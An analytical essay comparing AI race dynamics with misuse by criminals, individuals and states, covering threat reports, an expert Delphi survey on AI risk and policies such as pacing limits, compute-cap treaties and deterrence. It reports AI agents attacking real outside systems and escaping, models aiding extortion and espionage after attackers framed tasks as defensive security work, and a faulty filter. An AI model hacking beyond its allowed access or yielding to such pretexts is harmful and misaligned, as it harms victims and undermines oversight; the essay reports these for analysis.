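Competition can reward caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy one another's good practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. This is an anecdote from someone with an interest in the conclusion. But rivals have sometimes accepted the same scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in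 a pilot study of the danger from their internal agents, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

The pauses were temporary and applied to only some of the companies' work. The summer pauses came after agents had already attacked real systems. Because OpenAI and Anthropic paused at around the same time, neither lost much ground to the other. This resembles the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm slows down as long as its rival does. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs slowdowns that outsiders can predict and verify, instead of ad hoc decisions.

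Amodei also rules out stopping entirely, partly because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. So fear of rivals influences Anthropic's decisions, by its chief executive's own account. The company has still waited for weeks, but this fear makes a wait of years much less likely.

### Criminals, individuals and states

Evidence of misuse comes mainly from threat reports, in which AI companies describe harmful users they have caught and banned. Most of the criminals in these reports want money. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The agent helped choose which data to steal and wrote threatening messages. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Another criminal sold ransomware, programs that lock a victim's files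 until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thought this person could not have written the ransomware without AI.

In February 2026, Amazon described a Russian-speaking criminal, or possibly a small group, who had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker had limited skill and mostly exploited weak passwords on devices exposed to the internet. AI made the attacker much more productive but not able to defeat good security, so the attacker usually moved on from well-defended networks to easier ones.

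People acting alone have used chatbots to plan violence. A soldier who blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives, according to the police. He shot himself, and seven other people had minor injuries. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal investigators say he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Both men could have found such information elsewhere, so it is unclear whether AI made either attack possible or more harmful.

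States use AI in attacks even though they have the money and experts to attack without it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number. The attackers got the model to help by describing the task as defensive work for a security company. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign, though it sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as secret. North Korean workers have also used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies, sending their wages to their government, which is under sanctions.

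State-backed groups therefore belong in an account of the spread of AI, even though they are not small actors. They can benefit from a race without winning it or even building a model. They are also hard to tell apart from criminals. In a reply published with Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, Qi Haotian points out that states, companies and individual developers share much of the same technology, and that the source of a cyberattack is often difficult to identify.

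The cases above involved theft, extortion, spying and local violence. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, lists worse possibilities, including attacks on power companies, engineered germs and homemade autonomous weapons. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks of malicious users. It concluded that they mostly used AI to speed up old methods and did not gain new kinds of attack. That conclusion predates the much stronger hacking models of 2026.

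### Why misuse of open-weight models is harder to see

Most of these cases involve closed services, because the companies that run them can search for suspicious requests. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign through activity on its own accounts. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, investigators must find the model on a seized machine or infer its use from what the attacker leaves behind, and a program written with AI may look the same as one written without it.

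Ukraine's computer emergency team reported one exception in July 2025, a malicious program that used the open-weight model Qwen to write commands for stealing files. The team linked the program to Russian military intelligence. Investigators could tell that it used Qwen because it contained the prompts and contacted a copy of the model hosted by Hugging Face. If the attackers had run Qwen beforehand on their own computer and put only the finished commands in the program, it might have contained no sign of AI.

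Open models have also been linked to harm on a larger scale. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. It has warned since 2023 that offenders can download image-making models and use them offline, where nobody can detect them. Others can discover this misuse once offenders share the material, whereas a hacker or would-be poisoner need not publish anything.

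Counts of known cases cannot show which kind of model people misuse more. Suppose 100 criminals use closed services and another 100 run open-weight models on their own computers. If companies catch half the first group and police identify 2 percent of the second, the public record will contain 50 cases of closed-model misuse and two of open-model misuse. Better monitoring could make the record more misleading. Chan calls malicious users' search for the least restrictive system "safety arbitrage." If a company's filters drive such users to open-weight models, the company will report less misuse even though the total has not fallen.

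Misusers had reasons to choose closed services in 2025, since the closed models were more capable and their users did not need expensive hardware. Those reasons weaken as open-weight models improve and get cheaper to run.

### Gaps in the evidence

AI companies decide what to look for and what to publish about themselves. Anthropic's first search for escaped agents missed a case, and the company took eleven months to notice a fault in its filters. A company that searches harder will find more problems, so it can look worse than one that hardly searches. Reports of misuse have a different bias, because a dramatic case can advertise both the company's vigilance and the power of its product.

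The recorded incidents are also a poor sample of the dangers that matter most. Agents that leave obvious traces in transcripts are easier to catch than agents that hide their actions, and criminals who demand ransoms have to alert their victims. Competent spies and patient attackers are less likely to appear in the record.

The absence of a catastrophe so far also doesn't favour either account. As with nuclear war, several years without one are consistent with either a low risk or an alarming one, whether the risk comes from a few hurried laboratories or from many users. And for most of the time since chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022, models were much weaker than those that laboratories and criminals have now.

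## What experts say when asked about both dangers

Race models and uplift trials each deal with only one of the two dangers, but a survey can cover both with the same people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026 by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts on how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk might cause over five years. The risks included competition between developers, several kinds of misuse, concentration of power, and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

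### How the survey worked

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see how others answered and why, and can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with eminent colleagues, and the written reasons help people notice when they have understood a question differently from others. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

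Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of work on AI risk or governance. The researchers wrote to people in a database they had compiled, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and let anyone apply through a public form. Of the 826 people they invited through the database and nominations, 163 completed the survey. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Of those who named their type of employer, 45 percent worked at universities and only nine people, or 4 percent, worked at frontier AI companies, so few of the experts had direct experience of the competition between leading developers.

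The 24 categories come from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database of other researchers' lists of AI risks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was. They did this once assuming "business as usual", with no new precautions against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

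In later rounds, the survey form was already filled in with each expert's earlier answers, so it was easiest to leave them unchanged. Some experts still changed their minds, including one who revised their scores for competition after reading other experts' comments and concluding that many severe harms could begin with developers cutting corners. Others said explicitly that they were keeping their earlier ratings. The published averages reflect only the final ratings, so they don't show how much opinions changed.

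### Scores for competition, weapons, power and loss of control

| Risk | Experts with relevant knowledge | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95 percent interval) | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
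| Concentration of power | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |

These were the four most severe risks on average. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an AI system's own aims or an accident. AI that pursues goals that conflict with human goals, the category closest to loss of control, was not among the five most severe. Experts gave it about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, and 9 percent with pragmatic efforts.

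Competition ranked second for average severity, although the top three scores are the same after rounding. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) instead ranked the five most severe risks by their chance of catastrophe, which put competition fourth. The two rankings differ because average severity also counts lesser harms. Suppose an expert gives one risk 20 points for catastrophic harm, 30 for severe, 30 for substantial and 20 for minor, and gives another risk 10, 40, 40 and 10. Both have an average severity of 3.5, but the expert considers the first twice as likely to cause a catastrophe.

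The survey cannot establish whether experts consider weapons or competition more likely to cause a catastrophe, because the average for each lies inside the other's 95 percent interval. Those intervals describe uncertainty about the averages, and individual experts' answers varied much more. The width of the intervals and the number of experts imply a standard deviation of roughly 20 percentage points for competition and 30 for weapons. Since the averages are only 17 and 21 percent, many experts probably gave low figures while a few gave very high ones.

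When experts assumed pragmatic efforts, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell by more than half for competition and by about two-fifths for weapons. They may think races are easier to calm. One suggested that developers could jointly own an insurance company and police each other through it, but was less confident about rivalry between countries. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the race account, because it assumes that developers and governments all make sensible efforts, and so already behave better than that account predicts. The researchers deliberately left the efforts vague, so experts may have imagined very different policies.

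The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it, on scales from 1 to 5. For nearly all the risks, the median vulnerability rating for AI users and the affected public was 4 or 5. The experts rated the responsibility of governments, regulators and developers of general-purpose AI similarly high. They agreed especially often that these developers were responsible for preventing malicious use, even though someone else commits the harmful act. Experts who fear misuse and experts who fear a race therefore largely hold the same organisations responsible.

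### What counted as a catastrophe

In the survey, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a less tangible harm such as a worldwide loss of privacy. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey with the Queensland researchers, told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. Axios introduced the results as a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions, but the experts' estimates also covered catastrophes without mass deaths.

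Cyberattacks can reach the financial threshold much more easily than the threshold for deaths. Losses of $20 billion a year would add up to $100 billion over five years, and one expert argued that attacks involving AI already cost far more than that. An expert who counted only single attacks that reached the financial threshold would have given a lower probability. The 21 percent for cyberattacks and weapons could therefore combine forecasts of a deadly epidemic with forecasts of continued expensive crime.

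Some of that harm would happen without AI. In a reply to Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk. If they hardly changed, he suggested, experts might be attributing dangers to AI that it had not increased.

The scores also cannot be combined into an overall risk. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 percent. The researchers warn against this calculation because they did not ask for a combined probability and the risks are probably correlated.

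### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Forecasting studies cover narrower questions. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction. It asked them for the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people, and then how that risk would change if AI reached certain abilities.

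The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. At the higher rate, the risk over five years would be about 7 percent. That is well below the Delphi survey's 21 percent for cyberattacks and weapons, even though the forecasters used a lower threshold for deaths. But the forecast leaves out cyberattacks, other weapons and financial losses, so the two groups may disagree less than they appear to.

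In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts also considered a world in which AI enabled 10 or 50 percent of non-experts to make influenza. They expected two measures together to bring the risk back close to its starting level: keeping the weights of frontier models closed while making the models' safeguards harder to bypass, and requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

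GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only attackers who act alone. In its scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, which would cause an average of 12,000 extra deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so rare attacks would cause nearly all the deaths. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, with great uncertainty.

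Both forecasts depend on AI giving non-experts a large practical advantage. After the 2025 laboratory trial found that AI helped novices much less than forecasters had expected, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that superforecasters had predicted the trial's results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology.

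That is a reason to be cautious about the Delphi percentages, which come from specialists with no proven record of forecasting. In other research, specialists have often given extreme events higher probabilities than superforecasters did. The Delphi study reports estimates from forecasting tournaments of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but these were for catastrophes that would kill about 800 million people, so the gap does not show how much the Delphi panel exaggerated.

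Good forecasting questions are harder to write about competition than about epidemics. Anyone can check after 2028 whether an epidemic killed 100,000 people, even if its origin is disputed. To decide whether competition caused a disaster, people would have to agree on what the developer would have done without rivals. The Delphi survey's 16.6 percent is a judgement of that kind, and no later event could cleanly prove it right or wrong.

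### Do races still get more attention?

Bergal's impression in 2020 was that races received more attention than the possibility of very many people building unsafe AGI. Nothing in the Delphi survey suggests that experts now worry more about races than about misuse. Each of the 272 experts could pick up to three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their expertise. Cyberattacks and weapons was the most common choice, at 26.8 percent, followed by concentration of power at 23.5 percent. Competition was not among the top five, the fifth of which was chosen by 21.6 percent.

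The experts' knowledge of a danger is a slightly better guide than their concern to how much attention it gets, since people can worry about something that hardly anyone studies. Only 68 of the 272 experts claimed relevant knowledge of competition, which ranked 19th of the 24 risks on this measure, compared with 84 for cyberattacks and weapons and 125 for AI pursuing its own goals. This is still weak evidence, because the experts assessed their own knowledge and the way the researchers recruited them affected which subjects they knew.

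Policymakers may also pay more attention to misuse than to some dangers from powerful developers. According to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, risks from cyberattacks, misuse and threats to national security often get an immediate response, while concentration of power is treated with much less urgency. Like Bergal's, this is a general impression, and it does not mention races.

None of this tests Bergal's comparison, because the survey has no category for unsafe AGI built by many people. An expert who feared that outcome could have put it under dangerous capabilities or under AI pursuing its own goals, along with fears about a single frontier developer. Her impression may have been right in 2020 and may still be right about unsafe AGI built by many people, even if misuse now gets as much attention as races.

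### Comparing a cause with its effects

The category for cyberattacks and weapons does not measure the danger from small actors either, because it includes a government's autonomous weapons as well as attacks by one person using a commercial chatbot. It also overlaps with the category for dangerous capabilities. The researchers note that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in both.

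Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they rely on the same sources. In the published comments, one forecast of more powerful cyberattacks and one forecast of misaligned AI both extrapolate from studies of growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. If that growth slowed, both forecasts would lose support. The Delphi method can make experts' answers more dependent on shared sources, because participants read one another's reasons before answering again.

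Ranking competition against misuse is also a problem because competition is mostly a cause of harm, while a cyberattack or an epidemic is a harm that may have several causes. Of 100 equally likely futures, suppose 12 contain a catastrophic attack committed with AI and another eight contain developers losing control of an AI system. If releases rushed by competition made six of the attacks and six of the losses of control possible, misuse and competition would each score 12 percent and loss of control 8 percent. The scores add up to 32 percent, although only 20 of the futures contain a catastrophe, because the 12 that involve competition are counted twice.

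Six of the futures count towards both weapons and competition, so their equal scores would not mean that they are separate dangers of the same size. An expert who blamed those disasters only on the attacker or the AI system would score competition at zero while expecting the same futures.

In their comments, some experts traced harms back to distant causes. One put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40 percent, partly because governance failure leads to races, which lead to dangerous systems. Another attributed a teenager's suicide after conversations with ChatGPT partly to competition, reasoning that companies compete to keep users engaged. Anyone who traces causes this broadly will attribute much of the harm AI does to competition.

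Researchers could avoid some of this double counting by asking pairs of conditional questions, much as the Forecasting Research Institute asked about epidemics with and without certain AI abilities. They could ask how likely a catastrophe is if the leading developers keep racing, and how likely it is if they all advance at an agreed pace. They could also ask how likely it is if open-weight models stay a few months behind the frontier, and if they fall several years behind. The difference between the answers in each pair would be a rough estimate of how much danger comes from racing or from the spread of AI, though a world in which rivals manage to agree might be safer for other reasons too.

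## Policies against racing

According to the race account, developers believe that whoever is first will win a great prize, so they compete and rush, and their haste leads to catastrophe. Different policies against racing act on different steps in this process and need the consent of different people.

| Policy | What it tries to change | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary safety audits | How unsafe a hurried developer's systems are | The companies that sign |
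| A legal limit on pace | How far rivalry leads to haste within one country | That country's lawmakers |
| A treaty capping computing power | How far rivalry leads to haste between countries | At least the United States and China |
| Threats of sabotage | The belief that one state can win the prize alone | Nobody, though rivals must understand the threat |
| Keeping a long lead | How closely rivals press the leader | Only the leading state and its companies |

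### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

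- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, though Trump called it "morally binding".

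Gan expects that the audits would not slow development, because a lab that speeds up would still improve its odds of winning the commercial prize and bear only part of the danger it adds. If the audits made safety research 25 percent more productive and labs did not change their speed, the risk of catastrophe in Gan's main example would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing labs would respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 percent, which would leave the risk at 66 percent.

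Even so, that is nine percentage points less than before. The accord also covers ordinary mistakes, which Gan's model leaves out. An outside auditor might have noticed that a hacking test had a live internet connection, that some training runs had no monitoring, or that a filter had been faulty for eleven months. Internal warnings may not be enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such warnings should also reach board members who don't run the release schedule.

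The accord does not require anyone to publish the audits, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company was keeping its word, and a good audit would not reassure rivals that never saw it. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The government also reviews some models before their release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a May 2026 draft order allowed 90 days for the review, and that the final version allowed 30 after objections from industry and Sacks. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the president has in effect created a licensing system in near-total secrecy and without clear authority from Congress.

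A review of this kind delays a model's release, but the company can still use the model internally to help build the next one. The review could even make restraint harder, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer gap between building an AI model and revealing it makes a safe pace harder to sustain.

### A legal limit on pace

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to limit the speed of AI development, but did not ask for an immediate limit. By late September the letter had more than 1,300 signatures, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

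*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving developers enough time to make each model safe and evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting progress.

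Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to deceive, cheat or hack in any significant way. Researchers can now study these behaviors in real systems, and he believes another year or two of such work could greatly reduce the danger. This matters because delay helps in Gan's model only if safety research progresses in the meantime.

In November, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to control the pace of frontier development, including by blocking risky training. States could set stricter rules in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days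 before using it to help build the next. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait of 14 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*, newsletter post), which it may lengthen over time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour instead of stopping. He supposes for the sake of argument that AI will reach a critical level after six more generations of Anthropic's models. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

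The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. If the new model doubles the speed of research, 90 days with the old one accomplish as much as 45 days with the new one, so the company loses only 45 days. In general, a wait of W days costs W × (1 − 1/k) days if the new model makes research k times as fast:

| Speed of research with the new model | Loss from a 14-day wait | Loss from a 60-day wait | Loss from a 90-day wait |
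|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore slows a company most when AI is speeding up research most, which is when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest. Anthropic's version restricts only research meant to make future models more capable, so safety researchers can use the new model immediately and get a head start.

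A company that slows down alone reduces risk much less than a law that binds everyone. In Gan's example, if one of three labs cuts capability research from 50 to 5 percent of its computing power, the others cut theirs only to 44 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 65 percent. If all three adopt the 5 percent limit, the risk falls to 40 percent. One lab's slowdown can also make its rivals speed up. With four labs, Gan's formula implies that a small slowdown has this effect unless the commercial prize is worth more than eight times what each lab would have without it.

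### Catching a company that breaks the limit

Amodei relies on the embedded evaluators to detect cheating. They would need to see which models the company's researchers were using and for what purpose. Some work would be hard to classify, since a tool that finds mistakes in training code helps both safety and capability research. A company might also use an unfinished version of a model before its training officially ended and the waiting period began. A law would have to define precisely how to classify research and when training ends, and the evaluators would need access to computer logs as well as to people.

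Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Such supervision has a mixed record. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after supervisors had found many of its weaknesses, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Evaluators inside an AI company would likewise need someone with the power to act on their findings. No country has yet tested a legal limit on the pace of AI development, so the evidence that such a limit would work comes from models and from comparisons like this one.

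### Support and the charge of regulatory capture

OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. The more detailed proposals were not well received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry turning regulation to its own advantage.

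Parts of the plan could have that effect. A company worth a trillion dollars can easily pay for audits and resident evaluators, while a new competitor may struggle to. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. If it covers only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's voluntary version does, it delays the leading company and gives followers time to catch up.

An opposite criticism is that the industry would have too much control over its own rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but he objects to letting the companies police themselves, particularly when Amodei's company is winning. His objection supports giving the decision to a government, as Amodei's November plan does.

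Competition law is a practical reason to involve a government. Rivals who agree to hold back their products may look like a cartel, and Amodei concedes that some coordination is "legally challenging". Gan thinks the law could distinguish agreements about research speed and safety from agreements about prices or output, though he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

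An American law would not bind Chinese developers, whose best open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier in early December. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline in his second essay.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China said AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. President Biden and Xi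 had reached a similar but narrower understanding in 2024, agreeing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

These steps mostly address the danger of war. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's systems by accident, as agents have already done to companies and to an Australian government website, a hotline could help officials explain that the break-in was not an attack. But neither government has announced a limit on how fast it will develop AI, and the hotline gives neither a way to check what the other is building.

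There is some public pressure for more policies against racing. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

### Treaties that cap computing power

The most detailed proposals would limit how much computation anyone can use to train a model. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. The draft would ban training runs above a trillion trillion (10^24) operations and require owners to submit to monitoring any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The document describes these numbers as guesses. It notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections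 to later agreements between each country and the IAEA, and that an AI treaty could do the same.

The two limits support each other. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need about five years to perform a trillion trillion operations. Anyone who wanted to break the training limit sooner would therefore need a cluster large enough to require monitoring.

How easily inspectors could catch a violation depends greatly on where the cap is. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 500 trillion trillion operations to train Grok 4. The table shows what a run of that size and a run at the draft treaty's limit would need if each lasted 100 days, assuming H100s at 40 percent of peak speed and 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling:

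| Training run | Chips needed | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|
| 500 trillion trillion operations | About 146,000 | About 200 megawatts |
| 1 trillion trillion operations | About 290 | About 0.4 megawatts |

The larger run uses as much electricity as a small city, so inspectors could probably detect it from satellite images and power companies' records. The smaller run would fit in an ordinary office building, and newer, more powerful chips would need even less space. To enforce the lower cap, inspectors would have to know where nearly all the world's advanced chips were, including those bought before the treaty or smuggled across borders.

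Inspectors must also find out what a declared data centre is doing, since the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Yonadav Shavit describes one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model it was working on. The owner would later give inspectors a full account of the training, and they would rerun small parts of the training to check that the fingerprints matched. They would also track chips from the factory to make sure nobody had a hidden stock. The method could reveal a false account without requiring companies to publish their models, but governments would have to trust the recording equipment, and inspections could still leak commercial or military secrets.

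Better algorithms would gradually weaken any cap on training computation. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took almost six times as much computation as the draft treaty allows. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model fell threefold a year, developers could train one within the limit in less than two years. Draft treaties like this one would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Compliance with that restriction is far harder to verify than the number of chips, because a few people can do some of this research on small computers.

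The United States and China would have to agree first, and Taiwan and the Netherlands would be valuable partners because the most advanced chips depend on companies there. A halt would be expensive for investors, and the leading country would lose some or all of its lead. The draft's annotations allow for smaller first steps that do not yet shut down research and development. Two governments could start by registering their large computing clusters, which would make a later limit easier to enforce.

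Past weapons treaties offer some evidence that inspections matter. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme under a treaty without inspectors, while nuclear inspections helped make secret nuclear programmes slower and more expensive. But AI chips differ from uranium in that better algorithms make the same chips several times more powerful each year.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

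In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival were about to achieve AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat of sabotage is meant to restrain rivals who cannot reach an agreement. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to race because it cannot expect to achieve dominance.

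They think this situation already exists, because large AI projects are vulnerable. A rival could begin by spying, then covertly sabotage a training run, and then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Missile strikes would be the last resort. To make the threat more stable, the three recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection so that rivals don't attack out of ignorance.

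The deterrence proposal's main advantage is that it requires no signed agreement. But a deterrent needs a clear trigger, and a bid for AI dominance, unlike a nuclear attack, could look like ordinary commercial research until late in the process. One possible trigger is AI that automates AI research. When Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for this, a Chinese official following the doctrine would have had to decide whether the statement was evidence of a bid for dominance, a cautious legal disclosure, or an advertisement to investors. The official could start a needless war by acting too early, but would achieve nothing by acting too late.

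Sabotage may also fail to stop a project for long. In 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer program damaged perhaps a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. AI developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so an attack that interrupts a run may delay them by only days. To delay a project by months, a rival would probably have to destroy chips or power equipment, perhaps at several sites, which would be much closer to an act of war.

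The threat might not be credible for the same reason. In the 1960s, when China had few or no nuclear weapons, officials in both the United States and the Soviet Union raised the idea of attacking its nuclear facilities, but neither country did. Attacking data centres in a country that can retaliate with hundreds of warheads would be more dangerous. A government might still attack if it thought the alternative was permanent subjection, but both sides would have to guess how strongly the other believed that.

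MAIM could also encourage the secrecy that makes a race more dangerous. A state that fears sabotage has reason to hide its data centres or put them underground, which would make a treaty harder to verify. Fudenberg and Koh cite the threat of sabotage as one way the United States and China might sustain cooperation. The threat would work best as a deterrent to cheating on an agreement whose inspections already let each state see most of what the other was doing.

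### The case for keeping a long lead

Some argue that it is safest for a responsible developer or country to stay far ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues this for the United States in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that if a dictatorship is only months behind, the leader has no room for caution. With a larger lead, it can spend some of that time on safety and negotiate from strength. Slowing down before it has such a lead would, in his view, only help a rival government that may use AI to dominate others and may care less about keeping AI under control.

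The model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman supports part of this argument. When capabilities are public and enmity is at its maximum, widening the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.9 cuts the modeled risk of disaster from 70 to 10 percent. The United States also has much more computing power than China, so a longer lead may be possible.

A lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to improve safety, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm may first race some distance past the safe level, tolerating some danger because it profits from being ahead, and then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. Anthropic has promised to delay highly capable models if it is clearly ahead, but nobody has seen how a company or government with a two-year lead would behave.

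The leading developer must also protect its model's weights from theft, because a rival that steals them gains in a day what the leader expected to have to itself for months. Lotz reports that Anthropic delayed its next model partly to secure its weights. Such security also makes criminals less likely to obtain the model.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply to the case for racing in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that it is not in any country's own interest, for three reasons:

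- Racing greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. It leaves safety researchers too little time to be effective, and it can make nuclear war more likely by threatening the balance between rivals.
- The prize may be smaller than its advocates think, because the first country to build AGI might not be able to dominate the others completely.
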